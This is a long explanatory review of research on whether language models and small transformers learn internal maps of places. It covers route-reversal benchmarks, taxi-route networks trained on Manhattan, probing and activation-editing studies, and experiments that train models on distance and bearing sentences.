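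### Walking a route backwards

The questions in *TurnBack* (September 2025) contain most of the information the model needs. Researchers at Huawei and the Technical University of Munich generated 36,000 walking routes in 12 cities, including Toronto and Cairo. They gave models each route's starting coordinates and instructions, such as "Head west, continue for 75.9 meters", and asked for directions back to the start. A program then traced each answer on a street map and counted it as successful if it ended within 20 metres of the starting point.

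In principle, a model can reverse a route without knowing the city. Suppose a walk goes 100 metres north, turns right for 200 metres, then turns left for 50 metres. The walker ends up facing north, so the return route goes 50 metres south, turns right for 200 metres, then turns left for 100 metres. The model has to work out the final heading, reverse the order of the steps, swap left and right, and pair each turn with a different distance than on the way out.

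Eleven models attempted this. These are the success rates for three of them:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 925 m | 1,598 m | 2,032 m |
| Average number of turns | 4.6 | 7.8 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.5% | 7.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 6.3% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.1% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model on easy routes, and no model reached 1% on hard ones. A roughly constant error rate per turn could explain this steep fall, without any special weakness on long routes. Assuming that each turn on a route is equally likely to be right, independently of the others, Gemini's three scores imply about a 66%, 72% and 68% chance of getting each turn right. A model that gets roughly one turn in three wrong will almost never complete a route with 13 turns.

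The scores may also understate what the models could do. The researchers told the models in the prompt not to simply invert the steps, because they regard swapping "left" and "right" as a shortcut that avoids spatial reasoning. But under their scoring, the best answer is the original route walked backwards, which is what careful inversion produces. The program that traced the answers also caused some failures, although it reproduced 90–96% of routes well in tests with correct instructions in three cities.

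TurnBack does not test reasoning alone either, because knowing the streets would help. "Turn slight right" can mean anything from 11 to 44 degrees, so after a dozen such turns the words don't determine the exact final heading. When the researchers attached a picture of the street map to 200 easy routes in Toronto, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 6.4% to 43.7%. They acknowledge that the model may have read the way back off the picture instead of reasoning about the text.

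A simpler test comes closer to isolating reasoning. The researchers asked GPT-4o where a set of instructions would leave a walker relative to the start. One route went west for 100 metres, then right for 300 metres. Turning right from west means facing north, so the walker ends up north-west of the start. GPT-4o answered south-west, a mistake it could have avoided without a street map. Over 300 routes, it gave the wrong final direction for 32% of the easy routes, 56% of the medium and 85% of the hard.

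GPT-4o also gave different answers to the same question. The researchers asked for each return route six times, with random word choice switched off, and scored consistency from 0 to 100. On easy routes Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69 and GPT-4o scored 44. On hard routes GPT-4o scored 20. The researchers argue that a model with some knowledge of a route should at least repeat its mistakes. That is reasonable, but their measure doesn't test it well because it records how much the similarity varies from one pair of answers to another. Six answers that were all equally unlike each other would count as perfectly consistent.

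A separate quiz tested nine models' knowledge directly. All nine answered every question about famous landmarks correctly. They scored between 40% and 81% on questions about ordinary places, such as which district of Paris contains the Rue Saint-Jacques, and between 0% and 6% on questions about exact addresses and coordinates. So besides GPT-4o's trouble with directions, the models lacked precise street-level knowledge.

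The researchers blame both weaknesses partly on next-token training, but they overstate the problem. They argue that if the right latitude is 52.5167, training penalises a prediction of 52.5168 as heavily as one of 90.00, the North Pole. But by their own account, a model splits the number into "52", a decimal point, "516" and "7", so 52.5168 gets three of the four tokens right, while 90.00 gets only the decimal point. Their argument does hold for the last token, where an 8 is no better than a 1.

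### Street relations in words

In *Bilateral Spatial Reasoning about Street Networks*, Moratz, Daute and colleagues (2025) tested how far missing knowledge explains bad directions by giving models the knowledge and asking again. Their opening example is a request to GPT-4o for a walking route from Münster's central station to a street called Hafenweg. GPT-4o's route began on Willy-Brandt-Allee, which doesn't exist in Münster, and headed for the city centre, although Hafenweg is in the other direction. Several of the later streets were real but didn't connect.

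Moratz and colleagues then converted parts of Hamburg and Münster into sentences. The entry for Ansorgestraße in Hamburg, for example, lists the two streets at the junction where it begins, followed by Roosens Weg branching off to the right. The sentences describe only how streets meet and on which side they branch, with no coordinates, distances or pictures. GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered the same 40 route questions without this text and with it, and the researchers checked every route by hand.

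| | Without street relations | With street relations |
|---|---|---|
| All routes | 0 of 120 | 75 of 120 |
| Hamburg (38 streets, average route 899 m) | 0% | 87% |
| Münster (128 streets, average route 1,272 m) | 0% | 38% |

With the text, Gemini did best at 70%, followed by Claude at 65% and GPT-4o at 52.5%. The models could therefore reason well enough on 75 of the 120 routes once they had the facts, which is strong evidence that missing knowledge was a large part of the problem. The result also shows that a model can use a street network described only in prose, although reading that prose in a prompt is different from learning it in training.

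The other 45 failures are harder to interpret. Routes in Münster were longer and the models had more streets to search through, so they probably lost track in some cases, as in TurnBack. The text also contains mistakes, such as a Hamburg entry in which a street begins at a junction with itself.

A model can also give a wrong answer about a place because it accepts a user's false claim, even when it has the correct information and could reason from it. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez gave 16 configurations of open models written summaries of three neighbourhoods, one each in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi, and then presented false claims that the summaries contradicted. Whether a model resisted the claims depended more on its family and generation than on its size.

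### Facts and calculation

MultiGlobeQA separates factual knowledge from calculation more clearly than LimoBench does. It tests models on the same questions in three ways: with the question alone, with the relevant map facts in the prompt, and with both those facts and the ability to run Python code.

| | Question alone | With the facts | With facts and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7% | 57.0% | 60.2% |
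| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.4% | 35.6% | 61.6% |

Supplying the facts raised Gemini's score by 34 points, and adding code raised it by only 3 more. For Qwen, the gains were 31 and 26 points. The researchers nevertheless conclude that calculation is the bottleneck, because about 40% of answers were still wrong when the models had both the facts and code. Under those conditions, the four models tested averaged 94% on coordinates and 89% on directions, but 25% on shapes and 13% on converting locations into the codes of specialised global grids. Few people could do that conversion by hand, and LimoBench has no comparable task. For everyday questions about where things are, missing facts seem to be the larger problem, especially for a model that calculates as well as Gemini.

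Distances are difficult for newer models too. *Mind the Spatial Gap* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, on six cities, with the map data supplied in the prompt. Questions involving measurement were generally harder than those about other spatial relations. The models also generally did worse when given the map as a picture than when given the same information as text.

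## Models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan

When a language model can't find a street, outsiders usually can't tell whether the street was missing from the training text or training failed to turn the text into a map. Controlled training removes this doubt because researchers build a small world, generate every training example from it and train a new network on only those examples, so they know exactly what the network could have learned.

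The method became well known through experiments on the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as C5 and D6. The network never received a board or the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A non-linear probe could read the board from the network's activations, and when the researchers altered the activations for one square, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe also works if it looks for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including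 Llama-2, and found the board layout in all of them.

### Rides written as sentences

Vafa and colleagues used the street map of Manhattan as their world, with 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each ride is written as a short sentence, such as "312, 87, north, north, east, end", which gives the starting intersection, the destination, a list of moves in eight compass directions and the word "end". The intersection numbers are arbitrary labels and contain no coordinates. In training, the network only has to predict the next item.

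The researchers generated routes in three ways and trained a separate network on each set. Routes in the first set follow the shortest path. For the second, the researchers varied the street lengths at random, roughly as traffic would, and took the shortest path on the altered map. The third set consists of random walks, which reach the destination indirectly.

By the usual tests, all three networks had learned the map. Each chose a legal next move more than 99% of the time, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of intersections.

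### Compression, distinction and detours

As in Connect-4, predicting legal next moves is weak evidence of a world model, so Vafa and colleagues also compared the onward journeys a model allows after two different routes. They call the test compression when both routes end at the same corner and distinction when they end at different corners.

The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after different routes to the same corner. Suppose one taxi goes north then east, another goes east then north, and both arrive at corner P with the same destination. The researchers sample a continuation from the network after the first route, say "east, north, end", and check that the network gives each of those steps a probability above 1% after the second route. If it gives "north" only 0.3%, the pair fails.

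The distinction test compares P with a different corner, Q. A taxi can go east from either, so the next move alone doesn't distinguish them. But after one block east, it can turn north only if it started from P. The network should therefore accept "east, north" after the route to P and reject it after the route to Q. Recall is the share of continuations possible from only one corner that the network treats as such, and precision is the share of continuations it treats as such that really are.

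In the detour test, the researchers replace some of the network's moves during a ride with other legal moves that always leave a route to the destination.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall | Valid rides, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 74% |

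The network trained on shortest paths was fragile. Replacing 1% of its moves at random cut its valid rides from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut them to 8%. The network trained on random walks was far more robust, although it completed only 51% of rides when the researchers replaced 75% of its moves with the legal move it rated least likely.

The random-walk network's compression score of 0.50 can result from rare errors, because a pair of routes fails if the probability of a single step in any of 30 sampled continuations drops below the threshold. If each continuation has 60 steps, that gives 1,800 chances to fail, and a network that went wrong independently on one step in 2,600 would fail half the pairs. When Vafa and colleagues checked only the first step of each continuation, the same network scored 100%.

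They also drew a map from the random-walk network's rides. They sampled 6,400 rides between random pairs of corners and gave them to a program that started with the true intersections. The program drew a true street for each legal move. When a ride made an impossible move, it added a false street, choosing the one that let as much of the remaining ride as possible make sense. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that faced east, and many that could exist only as flyovers above other streets.

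Ordinary mistakes in otherwise correct directions might also produce a messy map. To check this, the researchers corrupted correct rides at the network's own error rate. The map built from those rides stayed much closer to the real Manhattan. The researchers concluded that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

### The map inside the network

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the activations of the same random-walk network. The network has about 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, each of which computes 1,600 activations per item.

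The researchers averaged the network's activations over many visits to each corner. To locate a taxi on a new ride, they found the corner whose average was closest to the network's current activations. At layer 18, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of corners, and 78% of the time for the worst corner.

The averages also contain the city's layout. A linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of corners it wasn't fitted on with an $R^2$ of 0.988, although the network never received a coordinate. The best Llama-2 score for places in New York was 0.359. The gap is still very large, even though the figures aren't strictly comparable, since the taxi probe works on averages over many visits and an untrained network of the same design scores about 0.5.

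To test whether the network uses the encoded corner, the researchers changed it in the activations. They picked two corners, X and T, that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi reached X, they subtracted X's direction from the activations (the average for X minus the average over all corners) and added T's. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that leads from T to the destination. It never chose that move without the edit, and it did so in 8% of cases when the edit used random corners. By comparison, when Chen and colleagues changed Tokyo's location to Buenos Aires in a language model's activations, the model's answer didn't change.

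The network's state also encodes how streets connect the corners. For each compass direction, the researchers fitted a probe that takes the network's current state and predicts which corner a move in that direction would lead to. On corners excluded from the fitting, the probes predicted the correct corner out of 4,516 in 89% of cases.

### How the network picks a move

The network first tracks the taxi's position, mostly by updating the positions it encoded a few moves earlier instead of adding up the whole ride from the start. When the researchers erased the earlier positions on rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy of decoding the current corner fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they left the last six in place, accuracy was 91.7%.

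The encoded corner then raises the scores of the moves that are legal there and lowers the rest. The probability of a move is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. On average, the corner's direction gives legal moves about +12 and illegal ones about −4, which makes a legal move

$$e^{12-(-4)} = e^{16} \approx 9 \text{ million}$$

times as likely as an illegal one, before anything else has an effect.

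The model chooses among legal moves using what the researchers call a goal compass. Two directions in its activations form a circle, and the angle on that circle gives the bearing from the current corner to the destination, with a typical error of 18 degrees. Turning the compass from "away" to "towards" raises the score of a move towards the goal by about 1.9 relative to a move in the opposite direction, which makes it about seven times as likely. That is enough to decide between two legal moves but far too little to make an illegal move likely.

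To test the compass, the researchers set it to a chosen bearing, and the taxi followed that bearing for the next 12 moves with a typical deviation of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of moves were still legal moves along real streets, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

### Overlapping codes

If the network has the map and uses it, something else must explain its bad routes. Beckmann and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how the network stores the corners. It has 4,516 corners to represent, but a space of 1,600 activations can hold only 1,600 directions at right angles to each other. It also packs the corners more tightly than it has to, with 90% of the variation among them in 244 dimensions. The directions therefore overlap, which is called superposition. The angle between a corner's direction and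 its nearest neighbour's averages 48 degrees instead of 90.

Because of the overlap, a signal for one corner also registers as a weaker signal for others. If the true corner has a signal of strength $s$, another corner whose direction lies at an angle $\theta$ to it will show

$$s \cos\theta + \text{noise}.$$

With $s = 500$ and an angle of 48 degrees, the reading for the wrong corner is about 335, which is 165 below the reading for the true corner. The noise in these readings is typically around 50, so the true corner nearly always has the highest reading. If $s$ falls to 244, the typical value in one group of failures, the margin is only about 80. With many wrong corners, one of them will sometimes have a higher reading than the true corner, and the network then picks a move that suits the wrong place.

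The signal weakens mostly in situations that were rare in training. Training rides typically start 9 moves from their destination, while the random pairs of start and destination used to reconstruct the map are typically 32 moves apart. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride with 20 or more still to go make up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% in this test, but 57% of the illegal moves happen there.

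The same account may explain why the map reconstructed from the network's rides looked so much worse than the map from corrupted rides. If someone mislabels one move in a correct ride, the rest of the ride still starts from the real next corner, so the drawing program can repair the break by adding one short street. But if the network mistakes one corner for another, the rest of the ride may follow the streets around the wrong corner, and the program then has to add a longer street to reach them.

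### Corners with the same legal moves

Corners that allow the same moves tend to have similar directions, although they may be far apart. The researchers sorted the corners into 104 groups by their legal moves, and 91% of corners were more similar to their own group's average than to any other group's. The network therefore most easily confuses a corner where a taxi can go north or east with another corner that allows the same two moves. After such a mistake, the next move is still legal, and the record of earlier positions often corrects the error. In tests, the network had the wrong corner on 1.5% of steps and recovered within five moves about two-thirds of the time.

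In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) had already found this kind of grouping in Othello networks and regarded it as a defect. They trained the networks further on small sets of invented labels that depended only on the board, then had them label new positions. Different boards tended to get the same label if they had the same legal next moves. This suggests that the networks generalized based on the legal moves rather than the whole position.

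Grouping corners by their legal moves helps a network predict the next move in a taxi ride, but a network that relied on it would do badly at judging, say, how far a corner is from the river. The Manhattan network also has internal directions distinct enough to identify nearly every corner, so the grouping doesn't show that it lacks a map. The invented-label test did not check whether the network could use that map for a new purpose, but the same 2025 study gives a reason to doubt it. A network that predicted planetary orbits accurately was then trained briefly to predict the forces on the planets, and the forces it produced fitted no sensible law of gravity.

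### How much do the overlapping codes explain?

The re-examination is most convincing on the compression test. Vafa and colleagues took a low score to mean that the network fails to recognise that two routes lead to the same corner. But Beckmann and colleagues correctly decoded the corner at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs, including the 94 that failed the test. They then changed only the destination. The network scored 0.98 when the destination was 1–4 moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away. The test was mostly measuring how reliably the network tracks its position on a long journey after the two routes meet.

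A high compression score can also be misleading. Very early in one training run, a network scored 0.40 because it gave the same wrong continuations after both routes, even though only 2% of its rides stayed on real streets.

The evidence that overlap causes the illegal moves is weaker. Overlapping corners plainly interfere in two categories that make up 49% of these moves. In another 29%, the position signal is so weak that the strongest wrong corner has almost nothing in common with the true one, and the researchers themselves say overlap does not matter in that range. In the detour test, this second group grows to 49%. A weak position signal is therefore the more general cause, and overlap makes its effects worse.

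As a final check, the researchers strengthened the true corner's signal after every move:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The repair prevented about two-thirds of the illegal rides, but only a quarter of the failed detours and a third of the compression failures. A stronger or better-placed edit might prevent more failures. The experiment shows that losing the taxi's position is an important cause of failure, but it leaves many failed detours unexplained.

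### The choice of routes

The favourable results all come from networks trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the networks trained on the other two sets of routes:

| Training routes | Corners decoded at least 90% of the time | Next corner predicted from a move | Complete set of legal moves | Compass error when steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 13% | 24% | 18% | 26° |
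| Shortest paths with traffic | 17% | 12% | 22% | 23° |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89% | 99% | 18° |

The networks trained on shortest paths represent direction fairly well but the street layout poorly. That is enough for rides like those in training, and it is consistent with the collapse in their performance after a few detours.

Vafa and colleagues' own probe located the taxi correctly 91% of the time in the shortest-path network. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 13%, which counts only corners that are almost always right and comes from a different method. On the same network, a trained linear probe reached 92% accuracy, while comparison with averages reached 54%. But the probe's directions were less effective for changing the position. Moving the taxi's represented position along them changed the next move as intended in only 21% of cases, compared with 36% for the averages.

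The variety of routes in the training data may explain the difference between the networks. Shortest paths rarely show a taxi turning away from its destination, so they give little evidence that such moves are possible. The amount of data can't explain the difference, because the network trained on shortest paths with traffic processed about 8.4 billion tokens, counting repeated passes, while the random-walk network of the same size processed only 4.7 billion. The result was similar for Othello, where the network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. But the amount of data could also explain the Othello difference, because there were 20 million random games and only about 140,000 championship games.

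### Training for a more compact map

Researchers can also change the training objective. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that a transformer can look back at the whole ride, so ordinary next-token training gives it no particular reason to keep a compact record of where the taxi is now.

They add a small helper network during training. Let $h_t$ be the main network's last-layer activations after $t$ items and $x_{t+1}$ the next item. The helper has to predict $h_{t+1}$ from $h_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ alone. The total penalty is

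$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{next activations}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{agreement}},$$

where the second term measures how far the helper's prediction is from the real activations, and the third how far the next-token probabilities from the predicted activations differ from those from the real ones. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each term. The helper can succeed only if $h_t$ already contains everything that matters about the ride so far. On a street map, that is the current corner and the destination, since together with a move they determine what comes next. The helper isn't needed once training ends.

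Teoh and colleagues trained networks on the random walks with and without this addition:

| | Next-token training | With next-latent prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Valid rides between new pairs of corners | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Compression | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Effective number of dimensions | 160 | 53 |
| Valid rides, 75% random detours | 85% | 95% |

The effective number of dimensions estimates how many independent directions the activations use, so the new objective made the network's record of the ride about three times as compact. The gain in behaviour is less impressive, because another method, which trains the network to predict eight tokens ahead, also reached 95% with detours while using 58 dimensions. The ordinary network here also beat the one Vafa and colleagues trained, which scored 0.50 for compression and 74% with detours. The ordinary network was smaller than theirs but went through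 the data six times instead of once.

Beckmann and colleagues measured the released networks and found that next-latent prediction raised the accuracy of predicting the next corner from 82% to 95%, but raised performance on adversarial detours only from 77.5% to 78.5%. The benefit was smaller still on web text. Teoh and colleagues trained networks with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, and next-latent prediction raised their average score on standard language tests from 58.8% to 59.2%.

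### Does the network have a world model?

The first two of the three claims about world models hold for the random-walk network. Researchers can decode the corner from its activations, and the network uses the encoded corner and the compass to choose a move. Researchers can also decode latitude and longitude, but nobody has shown that the network uses them.

To call a world model "learned", Li and colleagues also require that the same simple kind of formula cannot extract it directly from the input. The encoded corners probably meet this condition. A ride names only its start and destination, and a weighted sum of the start and the moves so far gives a rough position but not the exact corner, because blocks differ in length. The coordinates are less likely to meet it, because the untrained network's score of about 0.5 suggests that part of the layout is already in the data.

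The third claim, coherence for new inferences, holds for the network on short journeys but not reliably on long ones. The network reached the destination for 81% of random pairs of start and end points, most of them much farther apart than the pairs in training. A driver could often use it to get around a closed road near the destination, but not to cross the city when there are repeated closures on the way.

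The two teams largely agree about how the networks behave but disagree about what that behaviour implies about their internal maps. Vafa and colleagues count a world model as recovered only if a network accepts exactly the routes that the streets allow, and their networks fail by that standard. The random-walk network fails even though it contains an accurate map, because it sometimes looks up the wrong intersection. Vafa and colleagues still seem right that the shortest-path networks lack an accurate map.

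### Enough rides for every street

A network trained to predict the next token can therefore learn a city to the precision of a single corner, and it doesn't have to be huge. The smaller random-walk networks have roughly 85 million parameters, judging by the number and width of their layers, which is about one-eightieth as many as Llama-2-7B. Limited storage can't by itself explain why a language model lacks a map of one city, though it might explain why it lacks maps of thousands.

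What the Manhattan networks had was an extraordinary amount of data. The random-walk set contains about 450,000 moves for every stretch of street. To see how much of this was necessary, Beckmann and colleagues trained one of the smaller networks themselves and measured it along the way. Each training step used about 65,500 tokens, so their checkpoints can be converted into tokens per stretch of street:

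| Tokens processed | Tokens per stretch of street | Complete set of legal moves | Corners decoded at least 90% of the time | Next corner predicted from a move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 10,000 | 87% | 9% | 21% |
| 0.3 billion | 33,000 | 99% | 40% | 46% |
| 0.7 billion | 67,000 | 99% | 71% | 59% |
| 2 billion | 200,000 | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| 20 billion | 2 million | 99% | 99.6% | 83% |

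The network first learned which moves each corner allows, then which corner it was at, and last how the corners connect. Ten thousand tokens per stretch of street were enough for it to learn the allowed moves but far too few for the other two. These figures come from checkpoints partway through one long run. A network trained to completion on a smaller dataset might do better than such a checkpoint because it would go through its data many times.

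Even so, web text contains nothing like this for most cities. If each of the 32,709 cities in GeoNames needed as much text as the random-walk set, the total would be about 150 trillion tokens, or 77 times all the text used to train Llama-2. Most of those cities are much smaller than Manhattan, so the real requirement would be lower, but the text would have to describe only streets.

The taxi data is also much cleaner than ordinary writing. Every corner has its own number, so two places never share a name, and a sequence of moves from a known start leads to exactly one corner. The rides contain no mistakes, opinions or out-of-date streets. The model has no information about street names, shops or addresses, so it couldn't answer a question about the nearest pharmacy. The taxi experiments can't test whether a model can build the same kind of map from ordinary sentences about places.

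## Models trained on written descriptions of places

The Manhattan networks learned from strings of corner numbers and compass moves, but people usually describe places in sentences, such as "the library is 100 metres south-east of the park". If the compression argument is right, a network can build a map from enough such sentences. LeCun's claim that text holds too little information implies that it can't, if he means all text.

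### An invented town in sentences

To test this, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, invented a town 100 km on each side and scattered 1,024 points across it, labelled p1 to p1024. A program wrote sentences giving the distance and bearing (the direction in degrees) from one point to another, without any coordinates. The researchers further trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with half a billion parameters, on these sentences. They then asked it about pairs of points that no sentence had related in either direction.

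| Share of pairs in training | Distance error on new pairs | Bearing error on new pairs | Position error of a non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.11% | 0.79% | 1.2 km |
| 60% | 0.85% | 3.67% | 1.3 km |
| 40% | 2.63% | 5.36% | 2.1 km |

Two random points in a square this size are about 52 km apart on average, so an error of 0.11% of that distance is roughly 60 metres, and an error of 2.63% is about 1.4 km. Before the extra training, the same kind of probe was off by 39 km, about the same error as always guessing the centre of the square.

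The 0.11% error came from the best of three runs that differed only in their random seed. The other two had errors of 0.46% and 0.89%. The error also stayed below 1% when the labels were split into several tokens, as most real names are (0.93%), and when the points were 1,000 real places in Shanghai under anonymous labels (0.30%). Larger versions of Qwen, with up to 7 billion parameters, did no better than the smallest.

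The model could also use what it had learned to answer a different kind of question. Xia and colleagues briefly trained it to judge whether a point lies inside a circle around another point, or inside a triangle formed by three others. On the quarter of the points left out of this training, the model was right 97% of the time for circles and 98% for triangles, although its only information about those points was text giving their distances and bearings. By the definition used here, that is a usable world model of the town. LeCun is therefore wrong about text in general, though he could still be right about the text that people happen to write.

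A probe can miss information that a model has. When Xia and colleagues trained the model only on the answers to questions, instead of on every word, its distance error on new pairs fell to 0.003%, but the probe's position error rose to 23 km. A model can't give distances that accurately for new pairs without precise information about where each point is. The probe used only the last layer's activations for the point's name, so the information was probably elsewhere or in a form the probe couldn't read. A poor probe score for a real city is therefore weak evidence that a model has no map of it.

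### Routes through the same town

In a second stage, Xia and colleagues trained the model on the fastest routes through the town, written as instructions such as "go east on r3 for 3 km, then north on r8 for 2 km". Roads run along every kilometre line, and some are faster than others. The researchers set aside 200 points to test the model on routes between them.

In one version, the training text included routes between these 200 points and the other 824, but none between two of the 200. The model gave the exact fastest route for 83.6% of the new pairs. Of the 5,656 routes that went wrong after the start, 4,725 failed because they went the wrong distance along a road. In another version, no training route involved the 200 points, and the model got none of the new routes exactly right.

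The zero understates what the model had learned. It had already learned the locations of the 200 points from the sentences about distances and bearings. On average, its routes began 5 km from the correct start and ended 10 km from the destination, while a model that skipped this first stage was off by about 50 km at both ends. But the roads were a kilometre apart, so a route that started 5 km away was usually on the wrong road and couldn't match the correct answer.

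The model also recovered poorly from changes to a route. Xia and colleagues took 10,000 routes that it had predicted correctly, changed one step in each and let it continue. When they swapped one road for another, the model's next choice of road was valid only 12% of the time, and its routes ended 27 km from the destination on average. When they reversed the direction of a step, the routes ended 56 km away. The model recovered better at corners where many training routes had turned.

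Xia and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge of the road network is fragmented. This may be due to their choice of routes more than their use of sentences. Every training route was a fastest path, and *World Modeling in Transformers* found a much more accurate street map in networks trained on random walks. Training on sentences that describe indirect routes would be a fairer test.

### Recognising a city from its distances

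Language models can also combine statements about a familiar place when its name is replaced by a code. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements about five cities identified only by code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. Each statement gave a distance or compass direction, nearly always between a coded city and a named one at least 2,000 km away. The researchers randomly shifted each distance by up to 200 km so that the models couldn't match it to a memorised figure.

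GPT-3.5 correctly named the city behind the code name 56% of the time. It also put a 57% probability on the correct local dish when the four alternatives came from nearby countries, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4 did better on the distances and the questions about the cities. No single training statement identified a city, so the models must have combined many of them. They did this during training. When GPT-3.5 instead received up to 200 of the statements in its prompt and had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, it did no better than the baseline.

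But the method worked only for famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 mistook it for Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby places in Turkey. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Treutlein and colleagues therefore chose well-known cities for the main experiment, so the 56% result is weak evidence of how well the method works for ordinary towns.

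A lack of information doesn't explain the mistake. In the main experiment, each hidden city was compared with 500 known ones. Random shifts of up to 200 km have a spread of about 115 km, and rounding to the nearest hundred raises this slightly. If the known cities lie in all directions, combining 500 such distances fixes a position to within about

$$\frac{120}{\sqrt{500/2}} \approx 8 \text{ km}$$

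north–south and the same east–west. Ankara and Istanbul are about 350 km apart. The text therefore contained more than enough to separate them, but the model favoured the better-known name, much as GPT-4.1 answered Akure for Emure-Ekiti.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with Google's Gemma 3 12B. They found that fine-tuning mostly adds one fixed set of numbers to the model's activations, which steers it towards a concept it already has. Adding such numbers directly at the code name worked at least as well as fine-tuning. The model almost never identified the city when they fine-tuned all its layers at once, but it did better when they adjusted a single middle layer.

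If that is right, the model learns that City 50337 behaves like Paris and then draws on what it has already learned about Paris. It doesn't have to place a new point on a map, and many roughly remembered distances might be enough to find the match. The model would have no existing concept to steer towards for a gym in West Lafayette that its training text never mentioned.

### The same text can produce different maps

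Xia and colleagues started from a model that had already been trained on a lot of ordinary text, which may have helped it with geometry. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small networks from scratch on short formulas such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which described 5,075 real cities named only by random numbers. The formulas covered seven kinds of statement, including distances, compass directions, angles and areas. The cities formed a recognisable map of the world in the activations of a network trained on all seven kinds, even though the network was never given coordinates.

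Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the finished network on statements about them. After learning only their distances, the network could answer questions about distances but couldn't use the new cities for anything else. Learning their angles helped with all the other kinds of question. When the new cities were in the training text from the start, the network placed them as accurately as the other cities, so the difficulty came from adding them later.

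The quality of the map depends on luck, even when the training text is identical. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 such networks that differed only in their random starting numbers and the order of the data. All predicted the training text about equally well. The researchers then taught each network to answer a new kind of question about angles. Each training question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two. Scores on the test ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of the networks scored below about 20%, which Yang and Park count as failure.

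In a separate version of the experiment, giving the network the true coordinates raised its score from 17% to 90%, while giving it shuffled coordinates made no difference. An accurate map would therefore have been enough to answer the new questions, but most networks had formed one that was only good enough to predict their training text.

Yang and Park also trained networks on text that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. These networks formed two separate maps, and further training on the missing relations didn't join the maps in any of 25 attempts. Writing about a real city may have a similar gap. A guide to one street relates its shops to each other but seldom to shops across town, so a model could learn several neighbourhoods without learning how they fit together.

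### How many statements does a map need?

The 1,024 points in Xia and colleagues' town form

$$\frac{1{,}024 \times 1{,}023}{2} = 523{,}776$$

pairs. With 80% of them in training, the text covered about 419,000 pairs. Each pair appeared in both directions and six wordings, which comes to 5 million sentences, or 554 megabytes of text about one town, and the model went through it all ten times. Even the 40% version covered about 210,000 pairs, which relates every point to some 409 others.

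A distance and bearing from a known point fix the position of a new one, so 1,023 well-chosen statements, or 0.2% of the pairs, would determine the whole layout. Xia and colleagues tested nothing below 40%, so their results don't show how many statements a network needs in practice.

Each city appears in about 394 of Park's million distance statements, because each statement involves two cities. That is nearly the same number as for each place in the 40% version of the invented town, although Park's statements cover less than 8% of the 12.9 million possible pairs. Neither experiment tested whether a network can form a map from ten statements per place.

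Ordinary writing hardly ever states that a shoe shop is 340 metres from a pharmacy at a bearing of 62 degrees. Even vague relations such as "near", which gives neither a distance nor a direction, are sparse in text largely about places. *Exploring Spatial Representations in the Historical Lake District Texts* (2024) examined 1.5 million words of travel writing and other literature about the English Lake District. Place names appear 39,916 times in these texts, but "near" appears only 1,611 times, about once every 930 words. At that rate, 210,000 statements would take about 195 million words.

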